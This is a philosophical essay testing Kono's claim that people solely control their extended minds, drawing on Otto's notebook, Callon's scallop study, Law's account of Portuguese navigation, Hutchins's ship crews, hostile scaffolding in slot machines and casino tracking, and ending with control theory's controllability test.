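Suppose that a neighbour regularly borrows Otto's notebook without his knowledge and has changed 53rd Street to 51st to keep him away from the museum. The entry now matches Twin Otto's, and Otto walks to the same place as Twin Otto. But the neighbour can set a goal for the notebook and reliably achieve it, so Otto's control is not exclusive. His control is also not sufficient, because writing down the right address no longer ensures that he will find it there later. If she had altered a single entry by luck, she would have influenced where he went without controlling the notebook.

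The edited notebook still meets Clark's three conditions, and the neighbour's entry could come to feel as much Otto's own as the ones he wrote. Kono observes that people often remember information long after they have forgotten where they got it, and compares such information to money in a bank account whose source the owner no longer knows.

A defender of the claim could restore the 1998 requirement that Otto must have endorsed an entry in the past. The false address would then be outside Otto's mind, and the neighbour would control only writing that was never part of him. This reply is reasonable, though Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the requirement, but it does not account for deletion. If the neighbour tears out the pages that mention the museum, she decides what Otto can remember, even though he has endorsed every entry that remains.

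The second premise's emphasis on opposition is misplaced, because someone who edits Otto's notebook need not be his opponent. Suppose his daughter corrects the addresses in it whenever a place moves, without his knowledge. He now reaches his destinations more often, so he has gained control over where he ends up. But he has lost exclusive control of the notebook because she has access to it, whether she wishes him well or ill.

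Satellite navigation is one of Kono's own examples, which the 2022 paper describes as an extension of drivers' perception and memory. The driver chooses the destination, and in ordinary conditions that choice and her driving are enough to get her there. But the company that supplies the system can change the map and how the device selects a route, so she is not the only one who controls it. Her control is not independent either, because the device would soon be useless if other people stopped maintaining the satellites.

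Sufficient control is thus the only kind that someone has over all of Kono's tools, leaving aside the notebook that a neighbour has altered. But it doesn't separate extended minds from larger networks. In Hutchins's study of ship navigation, as Vaesen summarises it, no member of the crew has all the necessary knowledge and no central unit directs the work. The captain sets the goal, and the crew and instruments together achieve it. As long as the crew behave as usual, the captain's order may well be enough to bring the ship into port. If "alone" means sufficient control, then one person can control a ship's crew alone, though Kono wanted to contrast such systems with extended minds. Reading "alone" as exclusive control preserves the contrast, but the user of satellite navigation doesn't have exclusive control over it.

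### Objections and replies

Even the simplest tool depends on people other than its user. Otto can find the museum because someone taught him to read, and because the city numbers its streets in order. Hutchins points out that getting from page 48 of a book to page 53 takes much the same skill as getting from 48th Street to 53rd. Such skills belong to a network of shared practices that no individual designed. Kono similarly points out that mailboxes work only because people maintain a postal system.

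A defender can reply that depending on others does not mean being under their control. The manufacturer of Otto's notebook cannot alter what he writes in it, and a woman can reliably get a letter to her sister without running the post office. This reply works for makers whose work is finished, but not for a company that can still change the product, such as the supplier of a navigation system. It also fails if Gallagher is right that institutions such as the legal system can be part of a person's thinking, because a litigant may use the courts to work out what she is owed without controlling them.

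People do not fully control their own brains either, so asking whether they control an extended mind may seem pointless. Clark and Chalmers note that the brain temporarily loses capacities in sleep, intoxication and emotion. Hutchins sees the brain as a huge distributed system whose thinking emerges from interactions among its neurons, and it may have no inner controller.

The best reply is that control comes in degrees and that the relevant comparison is with ordinary memory. Otto has more control than Inga in one respect, because he can cross out an address he no longer wants, whereas she cannot forget one by deciding to. The absence of a controller among the neurons is no obstacle, because Hutchins holds that whether a system is centralised depends on the scale at which one studies it. A person can be the centre of a system that includes her notebook even if her brain has no centre. However,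 this reply supports only a weaker version of Kono's claim, that people can control their extended minds about as well as their unextended ones.

A more damaging objection is that trusting a tool is different from controlling it, and may even make control harder. Control requires some way to notice when things go wrong. Dotto, who doubts every name that comes to mind, would quickly catch a false one. Otto accepts whatever he reads in his notebook, and because of his illness he often has no memory to check it against. His trust makes the notebook part of his mind, but it also makes him easy to mislead.

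The usual reply is that a person can trust something by habit while keeping the ability to check it. Tomczyk requires that people consciously accept a tool as reliable at the start and monitor it from time to time. Tomczyk also cites the philosopher Robert Clowes, who proposes that an artefact is part of someone's mind only if the person can to some extent police and revise it. Trust is compatible with control if the person keeps this ability, but then the ability, rather than trust, supports the argument's conclusion that the person has control. Clark's three conditions alone would count a tool as part of someone's mind even if that person could neither check nor correct it.

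Adding such conditions invites the objection that the sole-control claim is true by definition, so no counterexample could count against it. Under these conditions, Otto's notebook would have stopped being part of his mind when the neighbour began to edit it, even though Otto noticed nothing and kept using it as before.

Kono could accept this, because a definition can be useful. Psychologists could use this one to identify which systems they can understand by studying one person and which require them to study a whole network, and that was part of Kono's purpose. But they could no longer tell whether a notebook was part of Otto's mind just by watching how he used it, because they would first have to find out who else could write in it. And no one could cite the claim as evidence that extending the mind leaves people in control, since any tool that took control away from its user would no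 longer count as part of the user's mind.

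## Networks whose parts resist or act on their own

Kono contrasted extended minds with wider networks, in which things may oppose people or direct them. Callon's 1986 study of scallop farming describes such a network. The three researchers at its centre had a clear goal and a method that had worked in Japan, but they could not make it work reliably in France.

### Scallops and fishermen in St Brieuc Bay

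During the 1970s, scallops almost disappeared from the waters off Brest, in Brittany. Starfish ate them, a series of hard winters cooled the sea, and fishermen dredged for them all year. Farther east, in St Brieuc Bay, the stock shrank more slowly. The scallops there lose their coral, or roe, in spring and summer, and customers prefer scallops with coral, so the fishermen stayed ashore for half the year.

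The researchers, who worked for a French public ocean research institute, had seen a possible remedy in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea for scallop larvae to attach to. Once the young scallops were large enough, the growers scattered them on the sea bed to mature for two or three years. Callon divides the attempt to copy this in France into four "moments", which can overlap.

The first is problematisation, in which the researchers defined the problem so as to make themselves indispensable. They named three other parties and gave each an interest: the scallops in surviving, the fishermen in a long-term income, and fellow scientists in learning about a neglected species. They argued that all three interests depended on one question, whether larvae of the local species attach themselves to anything. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point, because none of the parties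 could reach their goal without an answer to it, and therefore without the researchers.

Interessement, the second moment, means placing something between an ally and whatever might draw the ally away. For the larvae, this was the collector, a bag of fine netting with a support inside. The bag let water through but kept out starfish and sheltered the larvae from currents and dredges. The researchers used meetings and graphs of the falling stock with the fishermen's representatives, and conference talks and papers with other scientists.

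The third moment is enrolment, when the parties take up their roles. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Four of the researchers' six lines of collectors worked properly before other things interfered. More larvae attached in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the sea floor. They developed more slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair, which were too compressed to let water circulate. They let go when the lines moved or the collectors rubbed together. Callon describes all this adjustment as negotiation. The other scientists accepted the results provided the researchers acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

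In the last moment, mobilisation, a few members of each group come to stand for the rest. In November 1974, the researchers presented tables and curves to specialists at the Oceanographic Centre in Brest. About a hundred larvae were enough to convince the scientists that the scallops of the bay attach themselves. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes. A few delegates likewise spoke for all the fishermen.

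Neither the scallops nor the fishermen behaved as their representatives had. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty. The researchers blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first successful season were growing on the floor of the bay, inside a protective belt of concrete. One Christmas Eve, which Taylor (2005) dates to 1976, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up. Scallops fetch their highest prices at Christmas, and the fishermen had never personally agreed to wait. The head of the researchers' laboratory and the experiment's funders began to have doubts.

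Callon treats the two failures as parallel, but they may show different things about control. The fishermen went along with the plan for a time and then broke with it. The larvae may never have been part of it, since Callon allows that the first attachments could have been accidental. If they were, the researchers never had control of the larvae to lose. Shepherd treats control as a rate of success across many circumstances, so one good season is not enough to tell control from luck.

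The researchers then altered the collectors and began a campaign to educate the fishermen. By 1984, a fisherman who worked five hours a week for half the year could clear about £25,000. Callon attributes this to the alliances formed over the decade, and notes that the fishermen had secured privileges as a group. Some control over the fishery was evidently possible, but the three researchers did not have it alone.

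### How Lisbon controlled ships in the Indian Ocean

Law (1986), in *On the Methods of Long Distance Control*, describes a network that held together for much longer. In the sixteenth century, a small number of people in Lisbon influenced events in India and took over much of the spice trade. Law's explanation is that they had built a network of "passive agents", some of them human, which carried out the centre's wishes far away. Whatever Lisbon sent out needed five properties:

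- Mobility: the carracks, large cargo ships, carried enough supplies to sail thousands of miles from land with few stops.
- Durability: the ships had to survive the voyage intact. High wooden castles at the bow and stern made it almost impossible to board them from small craft.
- Force: the ships had to affect what they met, chiefly with cannon.
- Fidelity: the people on board had to go on doing what Lisbon wanted, and not change sides.
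- Return: ships had to come back with their cargo and with news.

A ship that lost its way was useless for all these purposes. European sailors navigated by compass, landmarks and lowering a weighted line to the sea bed, which they could reach at depths of up to 100 fathoms, or about 180 metres. In the mid-Atlantic there were no landmarks and the water was too deep for the line. In 1484, King John II therefore asked a small commission to find a method that would work outside European waters.

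The commission's method was to calculate the ship's latitude from the height of the sun at noon. The rule varied with the season and the ship's position. When the sun was north of the equator and the sailor's shadow fell to the north, it was:

latitude = 90° − height of the sun + declination of the sun

The declination is the sun's angular distance from the equator, which changes daily. If a navigator measured the sun at 70° on a day when its declination was 15°, his ship was at 35° north. He would sail north or south until he reached the latitude of his destination, and then turn east or west.

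The method relied on three kinds of agent, which Law calls documents, devices and drilled people. The main document was a table of the sun's declination, which condensed generations of calculation so that no ship needed to carry an astronomer. The device was an astrolabe, a disc for observing the stars, which the commission stripped down to the parts that measure height. The drilled person was a navigator who had learned the rules but did not have to understand the astronomy behind them. Each would have been of little use without the other two.

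The winds and currents were also part of the network, although nobody in Lisbon could alter them. Carracks combined square sails, which drive a ship when the wind is behind it, with triangular ones, which help it sail across the wind, so they could use winds that would have held back an older ship. Crews also knew the currents better and could choose routes on which the water carried them forward.

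Law notes that the Portuguese sensibly kept strategy at the centre, in Lisbon, and delegated tactics. Ships left in March or early April and could not return before June of the following year, so an order sent to India brought no reply for well over a year. The Portuguese also did not make everyone they met passive. Law writes of cannon bringing enemies into line, but defeated enemies have a side of their own, which an astrolabe does not, and they may fight again as soon as they are able to.

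Even the loyal parts of the network needed continued work to keep them passive. Lisbon trained its pilots thoroughly in the early sixteenth century but less strictly later, and one historian whom Law cites blames the laxer training for the decline of Portuguese seafaring. A poorly taught crew could not make the same use of the winds and the tables, even if these were as good as before. An organisation that replaced trained staff with AI agents would have to secure the agents' fidelity in some other way.

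Devices also need upkeep. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* gives the example of an overhead projector, which nobody in a lecture thinks about until it breaks down. When repairers open it, what had seemed a single reliable object turns out to be many parts, any of which can fail.

The same centre may therefore be able to control a network in one decade and not in the next, even if the network contains the same kinds of people and things. This complicates Kono's contrast between extended minds and wider networks, because passivity then depends partly on what people do to maintain it. Otto only has to keep his notebook dry and stop other people from writing in it. Lisbon needed shipyards, a training school and a steady supply of new sailors to replace those who died on the voyage.

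Law inferred the five properties from a single success, so it is hard to tell which of them were essential. Law presents the combination of documents, devices and drilled people as a hypothesis to test on other institutions, and accepts that there may be other ways to control things at a distance.

### A crew that nobody steers in detail

Lisbon relied on making distant people predictable, but *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes sailors whose ability to adjust to one another helps keep a ship safe. The book is based on research aboard United States Navy ships in the 1980s. When a ship is close to land, a team of up to ten people works out its position about every three minutes. Two of them, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks and report their bearings. A third writes the bearings down and reads them aloud, and a fourth draws them on a chart as lines that cross at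 the ship's position.

Hutchins treats the whole team as a computer whose parts include people. The team can have abilities that nobody could predict from what each member can do. Each member handles a small part of the calculation, and some of the crew who move the ship cannot see where it is going. On an earlier voyage, Hutchins counted 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes from when the engines first slowed until the ship finished docking. A chief boiler technician on that ship said that in 21 years in the Navy he had never been on deck for an arrival or a departure.

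Such a team can reorganise itself when equipment fails. As one ship was entering harbour, an important piece of navigational equipment broke down, and the team had to do extra work to find the ship's position. After a rather chaotic period of trying alternatives, the members settled into a new division of labour. They had planned some of it, but much of it arose because each person dealt with whatever task seemed most pressing. Hutchins concluded that the team had found the solution before any of its members knew what it was.

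Such teams can also cope when a member fails. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier article by Hutchins, attributes this to how the team distributes its knowledge, including what members know about one another's work.

Nobody had set out to create the new division of labour, so nobody controlled how the team did its calculations. But the captain still had enough control over where the ship went. Parts that choose some of their own behaviour can therefore make a system more reliable for the person who sets its goal.

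This depends on the parts having roughly the same goal. Navy rank and training gave the sailors a common purpose, but the freedom that let them improvise would also have helped a sailor who wanted to run the ship aground. A captain worried about this might make everyone report everything. However, Hutchins simulated groups of simple artificial neural networks that exchanged information, and found that more communication was not always better. The simulation left out rank, fear and fatigue, so it is only weak evidence about real crews, but it undermines the assumption that a central controller always benefits from more information.

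### When a tool changes what its user wants

In these cases, the controller's goal stays the same but is hard to reach. Latour's example of a person with a gun, from *On Technical Mediation* (1994), raises the possibility that the goal itself changes. In the later version from *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, an angry person wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, and so picks up a gun.

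Latour distinguishes three outcomes. The person may return to the original goal, in which case the gun is merely a tool. The person may instead adopt the use the gun was made for, and so become the gun's instrument. Or the two together may acquire a third goal, such as killing someone the person meant only to injure. Latour thinks this last outcome is the most common. The gun changes too, for example from a sporting gun into a weapon. Latour concludes that action belongs to whole associations of people and things. For example, he says that the United States Air Force flies, not its B-52 bombers.

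The gun is a passive part by the definition used here because, unless it is faulty, it fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. The person can put it into any state they want and has complete control of it, but having it has changed what they want. A network can therefore direct people, as Kono feared, even if none of the things in it acts on its own.

The new goal seems to belong to the person alone, with the gun as just one of its causes, since a gun has no goals of its own. But this doesn't undermine Latour's point that what the person wanted beforehand can't fully explain the killing. The example shows that a tool can change its user's goal in this way, but because it is imaginary, it doesn't show how often this happens.

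### Passive, autonomous and antagonistic parts

A part of a network is passive if the controller's actions and known regularities fully determine how it changes, and autonomous if it selects some of its own behaviour. Either kind is antagonistic if its behaviour works against the controller's goal, whether because of its own aim, another party's design or its nature.

| Part | How its behaviour arises | Effect on the controller's goal |
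|---|---|---|
| Astrolabe | Passive | Helps |
| Current that sailors have charted | Passive | Helps or hinders, depending on the route |
| Scallop larva | Between passive and autonomous | Hinders, by its nature, when it does not attach |
| Starfish | Autonomous | Hinders, by its nature |
| Fisherman | Autonomous | Hinders, by his own aim, when he raids the reserve |
| Drilled sailor | Autonomous, but predictable in drilled tasks | Helps, unless he deserts or mutinies |

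A current can never be autonomous, because it selects nothing. It is passive only if people know the regularities it follows, so an uncharted current is neither passive nor autonomous for the sailors who meet it. Many things that go wrong in a network are likewise unpredictable without choosing anything, and would become passive if people knew more about them. The same current can also be antagonistic to one project and useful to another. The tides of St Brieuc Bay hindered the researchers, who found they could avoid the worst of them by placing collectors farther into the bay.

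The larva is harder to classify. According to the researchers, it sinks, attaches itself to the first obstacle that stops its fall, and lets go if something disturbs it. If it does nothing else, a biologist who knows these regularities can treat it as passive. But it is an animal responding to its surroundings, and letting go could count as selecting behaviour in a very thin sense. The classification made little practical difference in the 1970s, because the researchers could not predict what the larvae would do.

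A sailor remains autonomous however well Lisbon has trained him. Law calls him a passive agent because he takes his measurements as the rules prescribe, and in finding a latitude he does function like an instrument. But unlike an instrument, which can only break, he can also decide to desert, though drill makes this less likely.

Someone facing a passive antagonist, such as a charted current, can study it once and plan around it. An autonomous antagonist may respond to the plan, so its opposition is much harder to overcome.

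### Whether a scallop can resist

Callon writes that the larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors and calls the scallops dissidents, as if they had broken an agreement. An obvious objection is that this treats resisting and merely not working as the same thing. The fishermen who raided the reserve had reasons, and somebody might have talked them out of it, but larvae can't be persuaded to attach themselves.

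Callon warns readers not to see anthropomorphism in such phrases. His account depends on how the people involved describe the scallops' behaviour, not on whether that behaviour comes from genes or a divine plan, and a current can spoil an experiment without having a motive. Callon therefore need not believe that scallops can mutiny. But using the same vocabulary for scallops and fishermen hides a difference that the researchers had to take into account. They responded to the larvae by altering the equipment and to the fishermen by trying to educate them.

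In *Epistemological chicken* (1992), the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley raise a different problem, about evidence. They argue that if the behaviour of scallops helps to explain what happened in the bay, somebody has to establish how scallops behave, and that takes marine biology. Callon is a sociologist, so he must either do the biology himself or rely on the biologists. If he relies on them, his account is a conventional story about nature in unusual language.

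Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, say they are accused of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, the views that nature or machines settle human disputes. They reply that their critics assume every explanation must start from either nature or society. Latour and Callon want to explain how people come to assign some things to nature and others to society, so they cannot begin with that division. Using the same words for people and things leaves open how the two differ until the researcher has studied the case, and does not imply that they are alike.

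The reply answers the charge that Callon and Latour credit shellfish with intentions. It is less successful on evidence, since Callon knows only from the researchers' observations that the collectors were empty. To Callon's credit, the study attributes the explanations for the empty collectors to the researchers and does not endorse them.

A common vocabulary for people and things is useful at first to someone who wants to control a network. It discourages the assumption that equipment will work and only people will cause trouble, which would have been a serious mistake in St Brieuc Bay. But the controller then needs to know which parts can respond to countermeasures. If the researchers had built a higher wall around the reserve, the fishermen could have looked for a way over it or pressed their delegates to withdraw from the plan. The flow of a current would have depended on the tides and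 the new wall, whatever the researchers intended.

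## Tools that work against the people who use them

Like Kono, Aagaard (2021) complains that theories of the extended mind neglect opposition. In *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony*, Aagaard directs this complaint at 4E cognition, a family of theories on which thinking is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted through what people do, and extended into tools. Aagaard does not dispute that minds extend, but objects that these theorists idealise people's relations with technology by presuming that people and tools always cooperate. Aagaard's two examples of conflict are bad habits and deskilling, the loss of an ability that a person no longer exercises.

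In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett agrees that the literature favours beneficial examples, but doubts that a dogma is responsible. Someone who wants to show that thinking can extend beyond the head will naturally start with thinking that works, such as Inga's recall of an address, and then show that a notebook could do the same job. Clark also devoted a chapter of an earlier book to possible harms. This is a fair defence of the theorists, but it doesn't support the sole-control claim, because examples chosen to show that minds can extend are a poor sample for judging whether people control their extended minds.

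### What makes a tool hostile

Bad habits and lost skills can harm a person without benefiting anyone else. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding* (2023), describe harm from which somebody profits. They define scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. It is benign if it changes them in ways that serve the person attempting the task, as a calendar normally does. It is hostile if it meets two conditions:

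- It undermines the interests of the person attempting the task.
- It serves the interests of another agent, who has some influence over where it is or how it works.

The influence requirement excludes accidents. Suppose a man spends so long arranging an attractive planning app that he loses a contract to a competitor. The competitor benefits, but the app is hostile only if she influenced what happened, for example by recommending it in the hope that it would waste his time.

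Hostility is therefore relative to a task and to the interests of two parties. If a neighbour changes one address in Otto's notebook to keep him away from the museum, the notebook becomes hostile for finding the museum but remains a good guide to everywhere else. Harm to third parties does not make a tool hostile, so a risk score that helps a caseworker do her job but is unfair to claimants is not hostile scaffolding for her.

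Timms and Spurrett also distinguish shallow from deep scaffolding, though the difference is one of degree. Shallow scaffolding is a cue or label, such as a sign on a door. Deep scaffolding does a significant part of the computing outside the head. They compare a month planner with a bag marked "April" that contains a scrap of paper for each engagement. Both hold the same facts, but the planner lets someone find two free weekdays in a row at a glance, because its layout turns a question about time into one about space.

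Both the shallow and the deep kind can be hostile. In a shallow case, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. As a deep case, Spurrett imagines a community that lives by raiding ships that run aground. It supplies sailors with charts that are reliable except near its own rocks, where they show a clear passage. A navigator can plot his course on such a chart perfectly and still hit the rocks, because the error is in the part of the calculation that the chart does for him.

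A 2025 collection of papers in the journal *Topoi* covers a wider range of harms. Its editors, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), hold in *Introduction: Scaffolding Bad* that tools and social practices contribute a great deal to people's thinking, but take no side on whether these are ever parts of minds. Some of the harms are unintended. Carranza-Pinedo and Diprossimo (2025), in *Scaffolding and Individuality in Early Childhood Development*, argue that adults who help young children complete tasks or learn skills can inadvertently damage the children's wellbeing, understood in terms of what a person is able to achieve. *Selective Permeability and Situated Cognitive Harm in Multicultural Classrooms* (2025) argues that one classroom can support some students and disadvantage others, because what a setting invites people to do depends partly on their cultural background.

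Support that harms the person using it is hostile by Timms and Spurrett's criteria only if someone who shaped it gains from the harm. But it can still be antagonistic, as the starfish were in St Brieuc Bay. A child who gets too much of the wrong help may end up with less control over her own activities, even if no one else has gained control of them.

### How a slot machine hides its odds

Timms and Spurrett's main example of deep hostile scaffolding is the electronic gambling machine. They focus on a decision every player faces repeatedly, whether to continue. A player who stops gambling also stops losing, so her interests and the casino's can diverge when she makes that decision. They don't assume that players want to win money overall, since many play for fun.

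The reels of an old mechanical slot machine were a fair guide to its odds. Three reels with 22 stops each have 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible outcomes, so the jackpot had to come up at least once in 10,648 plays on average, which limited its size. *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* (Telnaes, 1984), a patent, describes a design that removed this limit. A computer picks a random number for each reel from a range larger than the number of stops. Each number is assigned to a stop, with many numbers for some stops and only one for others. The reel then turns to the stop that matches the number, so it only displays a result the computer has already chosen.

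Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, gives the complete allocation for one reel of an actual game, with 22 visible stops and 64 numbers:

| Symbol | Visible stops | Apparent chance | Numbers | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double 7 | 2 | 9.1% | 2 | 3.1% |
| Single 7 | 3 | 13.6% | 3 | 4.7% |
| Triple bar | 2 | 9.1% | 6 | 9.4% |
| Double bar | 2 | 9.1% | 10 | 15.6% |
| Single bar | 2 | 9.1% | 14 | 21.9% |
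| Blank | 11 | 50.0% | 29 | 45.3% |

The reel carries as many double sevens as single bars, but a single bar comes up seven times as often. If all three reels were like this one, a player judging by the symbols she could see would expect three double sevens once in 1,331 plays, but they would actually come up once in 32,768. At a dollar a play, a $5,000 jackpot would look far too generous to her, but it would cost the casino an average of only about 15 cents a play.

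Even people in the industry made this mistake. At a 1983 hearing of Nevada's gaming regulators, Colin Foster of Casino Electronics described taking his mother-in-law to a Las Vegas casino that was trying out the new machines. He told her to play the one with a $2,500 jackpot because he thought the casino was offering so much by mistake. Foster was at the hearing to oppose the machines, but his story is believable because he couldn't have discovered his error by looking at the reels.

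The allocation also affects how often players nearly win. The blanks on either side of each double seven have four numbers apiece, and the machine's window shows the stops just above and below the winning line. A given double seven stops just above or below the line eight times for every time it lands on it. If each stop had a single number, it would do so only twice. Harrigan shows that frequent near misses come from a separate decision to cluster numbers on the blanks beside the best symbols. Timms and Spurrett call them an inevitable by-product of reel mapping, but a designer could put the extra numbers elsewhere. This strengthens the case that the machines are hostile, because a deliberate choice is harder to excuse than a side effect. In 1989, Nevada's regulators ruled against one manufacturer's method of creating near misses on the winning line, but accepted those that reel mapping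 creates above and below it (Harrigan 2008).

In some activities, a near miss is useful information. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* gives the example of a novice basketball player whose throws come closer to the hoop as her technique improves. On a slot machine, a near miss reveals no more about the next win than any other loss. Timms and Spurrett acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether near misses prolong play, but the reels misrepresent the odds either way.

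There is good evidence that the misrepresentation was intentional. Telnaes wanted to allow larger jackpots, prevent tampering and cut manufacturing costs, but the patent also stresses the importance of a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". At the 1983 hearing, the president of a distributor for Bally, a large manufacturer, warned in a letter that the reels would mislead players. He added that Bally would design such machines itself if the regulators approved them and there was demand for them.

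### A machine that adjusts to its player

Reel mapping treats all players alike, but player tracking lets casinos treat each one differently. Casinos record the value of every bet, how fast a customer presses the button, when she takes breaks and what she eats and drinks. Timms and Spurrett, drawing on research by the anthropologist Natasha Schüll, describe a 2005 plan by the casino company Harrah's. Its system estimated how much each customer could lose before she gave up, which the company called her "pain point". Shortly before she reached it, a "Luck Ambassador" would arrive with a voucher for a meal, a show or more gambling. Customers disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as giving players machine credits that they can bet but not exchange for cash.

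Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* quotes a supplier that tells casinos they can change the balance on any game at any time and "send rewards in the midst of a losing streak". This is marketing, so it is better evidence of what the product is for than of how well it works.

A slot machine reel with a fixed mapping is antagonistic to the player by design, but it does not respond to her. A tracking system is also autonomous, because it adjusts some of its behaviour according to what she does. If she usually leaves after five losses in a row, the system can send her credits after the fourth. If she becomes less patient, it can send them after the third.

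Casinos have also weakened a tool that players used to limit their own gambling. Spurrett points out that people could once limit their losses by bringing only the cash they were willing to lose. Running out made them stop and think. Casino kiosks now let customers draw on several accounts and get around daily withdrawal limits, and some jurisdictions allow bank-card terminals on the machines themselves. The player still makes all the decisions, but fewer things prompt her to leave.

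One could defend the casinos by saying that customers choose to be there, and customers' dislike of the Luck Ambassadors suggests that they want uninterrupted play. Timms and Spurrett reply that someone who came for fun must still decide when to stop, and that nobody who isn't addicted to gambling has an interest in becoming addicted. They cite Schüll's findings that machine gamblers become addicted much faster than other gamblers. These findings concern the machines as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm comes from reel mapping or tracking.

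*Away from Home*, a paper on hostile atmospheres in sport, rejects the assumption that hostile scaffolding must set back a person's overall interests. It argues that scaffolding can be hostile to only some of a person's interests, and can wrong people by disrespecting them as well as by harming them. On this view, a player deceived by the reels could have a legitimate complaint even if she enjoyed her evening and lost very little.

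### Why trust makes exploitation easier

Trusting a tool automatically, as Clark's conditions require, saves people effort, which is often why they want the tool. But it also exposes them to anyone who can alter the tool, as it exposed Otto to his neighbour.

Spurrett illustrates the danger with reed warblers, which raise cuckoo chicks in their nests as their own. He imagines warblers that place a marker in the nest after each feeding trip and stop for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could get extra meals by pushing a marker out now and then, without deceiving the warbler's senses or interfering with its brain. The trick would fail on a warbler that kept count in its head. Moving part of its memory into the nest gives the warbler a convenient tool, but it also gives the chick a new way to exploit the bird.

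Slot machine manufacturers have worked hard to win this kind of trust. According to Timms and Spurrett, Bally once led the market because its handles felt as if they were loading real springs. Later machines let players stop the reels themselves. Stopping the reels did not affect the result, but players seemed to feel that it did, and they played for significantly longer.

Experience does not always protect people from a tool that works against them. In Ontario, the regulator approves slot machines that look identical but pay back different shares of what people bet. Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *Government Sanctioned “Tight” and “Loose” Slot Machines*, simulated 2,000 first-time players who each started with $100 and played until they lost it all, on either an 85 or a 98 per cent payback version of the same game. The median player's experience did not differ significantly between the two.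 Regular players might eventually notice a difference, but a newcomer is unlikely to learn from one visit which version she has been playing.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who introduced the idea of hostile informational environments, doubts that people often exploit one another this way, except in one-to-one dealings such as tampering with Otto's notebook. Nobody would forge a city's underground maps to misdirect one passenger, who could easily check another copy. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment and profits from anyone who enters, so it doesn't need to single out a victim. A phone app's provider can have similar control over what users see. Spurrett predicts that any form of manipulation will probably occur if its producer can discover it and profit from it. This prediction rests on incentives, which regulation can change, and is not an estimate of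 how many tools are hostile.

### What hostile tools do to the sole-control claim

A casino's slot machine is not a clear counterexample to Kono, because a player does not carry it with her, and Timms and Spurrett argue only that it scaffolds her thinking. However, a gambling app on a phone she always carries could meet all of Clark's conditions if she trusted what it displayed. The false chart could also meet them for a navigator who always used it.

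Kono could say that a hostile tool was never part of its user's mind. As with Otto's edited notebook, this would risk making the sole-control claim true by definition. It would also give minds odd boundaries. Because hostility is relative to a task, the navigator's chart would be part of his mind on most voyages but not near the raiders' rocks, though he used it in exactly the same way. The rule would also be stricter for tools than for brains, since cravings often work against a person's interests and nobody concludes that they are outside her mind.

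Excluding hostile tools would also weaken a moral argument for the extended mind. Spurrett notes Clark's argument that recognising extended minds helps people appreciate how serious some harms are. Destroying Otto's notebook, for example, seems worse if it is part of his mind. Someone who excludes hostile tools cannot say the same about a company that exploits a person through a device she relies on, because being used to exploit her would exclude the device from her mind.

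The alternative is to accept that the tool is part of the mind, and that an extended mind can therefore contain parts that work against the user. This follows from Clark's conditions as he wrote them. Kono would then have to give up the claim that the user has exclusive control, and with it the contrast between extended minds and wider networks. That would be awkward, because Kono criticised others for neglecting opposition.

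Accepting that a device can be part of a user's mind and still work against her also makes her interests harder to identify. If a player's desire to continue comes partly from a device that is part of her, the desire seems to be her own. Anyone who still calls the device hostile must distinguish what is good for her from what her extended mind inclines her to want. Timms and Spurrett allow for this distinction because they hold that people may not know or appreciate their own interests, but they admit that these interests can be difficult to identify.

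Control can also be divided between the user and the designer. The player controls each act, such as pressing the button or leaving, while the designer and the casino control the overall pattern, including the share of bets that the machine pays back and how long people play on average. On a million one-dollar bets, the casino would keep about $150,000 with the 85 per cent version of the Ontario game and about $20,000 with the 98 per cent version. The player cannot change the version and may be unable to tell which one she is playing.

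Small influences on individual acts can have a large effect on overall behaviour. Suppose a player has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping after each spin, so that she plays 100 spins on average. If well-timed credits reduce this chance to 1 in 200, the average doubles to 200 spins. On any one spin, the credits raise her chance of continuing only from 99 to 99.5 per cent. But if the casino can reliably produce this result across thousands of customers, it controls how long they play on average, though not when any particular customer leaves.

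This division fits the casino well and does not depend on where the mind ends, but it preserves very little of the sole-control claim. Nobody doubted that the player pressed the button, and what she stands to lose, her money and her time, depends mostly on the pattern. Her control also doesn't always follow this division. A player who is too addicted to stop may not control even her individual acts. If she leaves her bank cards at home and brings $50 in cash, however, she controls part of the pattern too, because the casino's credits cannot raise that limit on her losses.

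## How much of a system one controller can steer

A casino and a gambler each control part of what happens at a slot machine. Engineers can calculate how much of a system one controller can steer, and how much effort that takes, if the system is simple enough to describe with equations. Their results help test the idea behind Kono's contrast, that one person can control a small arrangement of tools but not a wide network.

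### A test of whether a controller can reach every state

Engineers usually start from this equation:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of numbers describing the state of every part, such as the temperature of each room in a building, and x′ is how fast each number is changing. The controller chooses the inputs, u. The table of numbers B shows which parts the inputs reach directly, and the table A shows how strongly each part affects itself and the others.

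In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási call a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. Dennett similarly defines control as the ability to put a thing into any state in its normal range.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for this property in the 1960s. For a system with n parts, one writes these columns side by side:

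C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable if and only if rank(C) = n, where n is the number of parts in the system. The columns of B give the directions in which the inputs push the system directly. The columns of AB give the directions in which it moves after the push has passed through one link, and so on. The rank is the number of these directions that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

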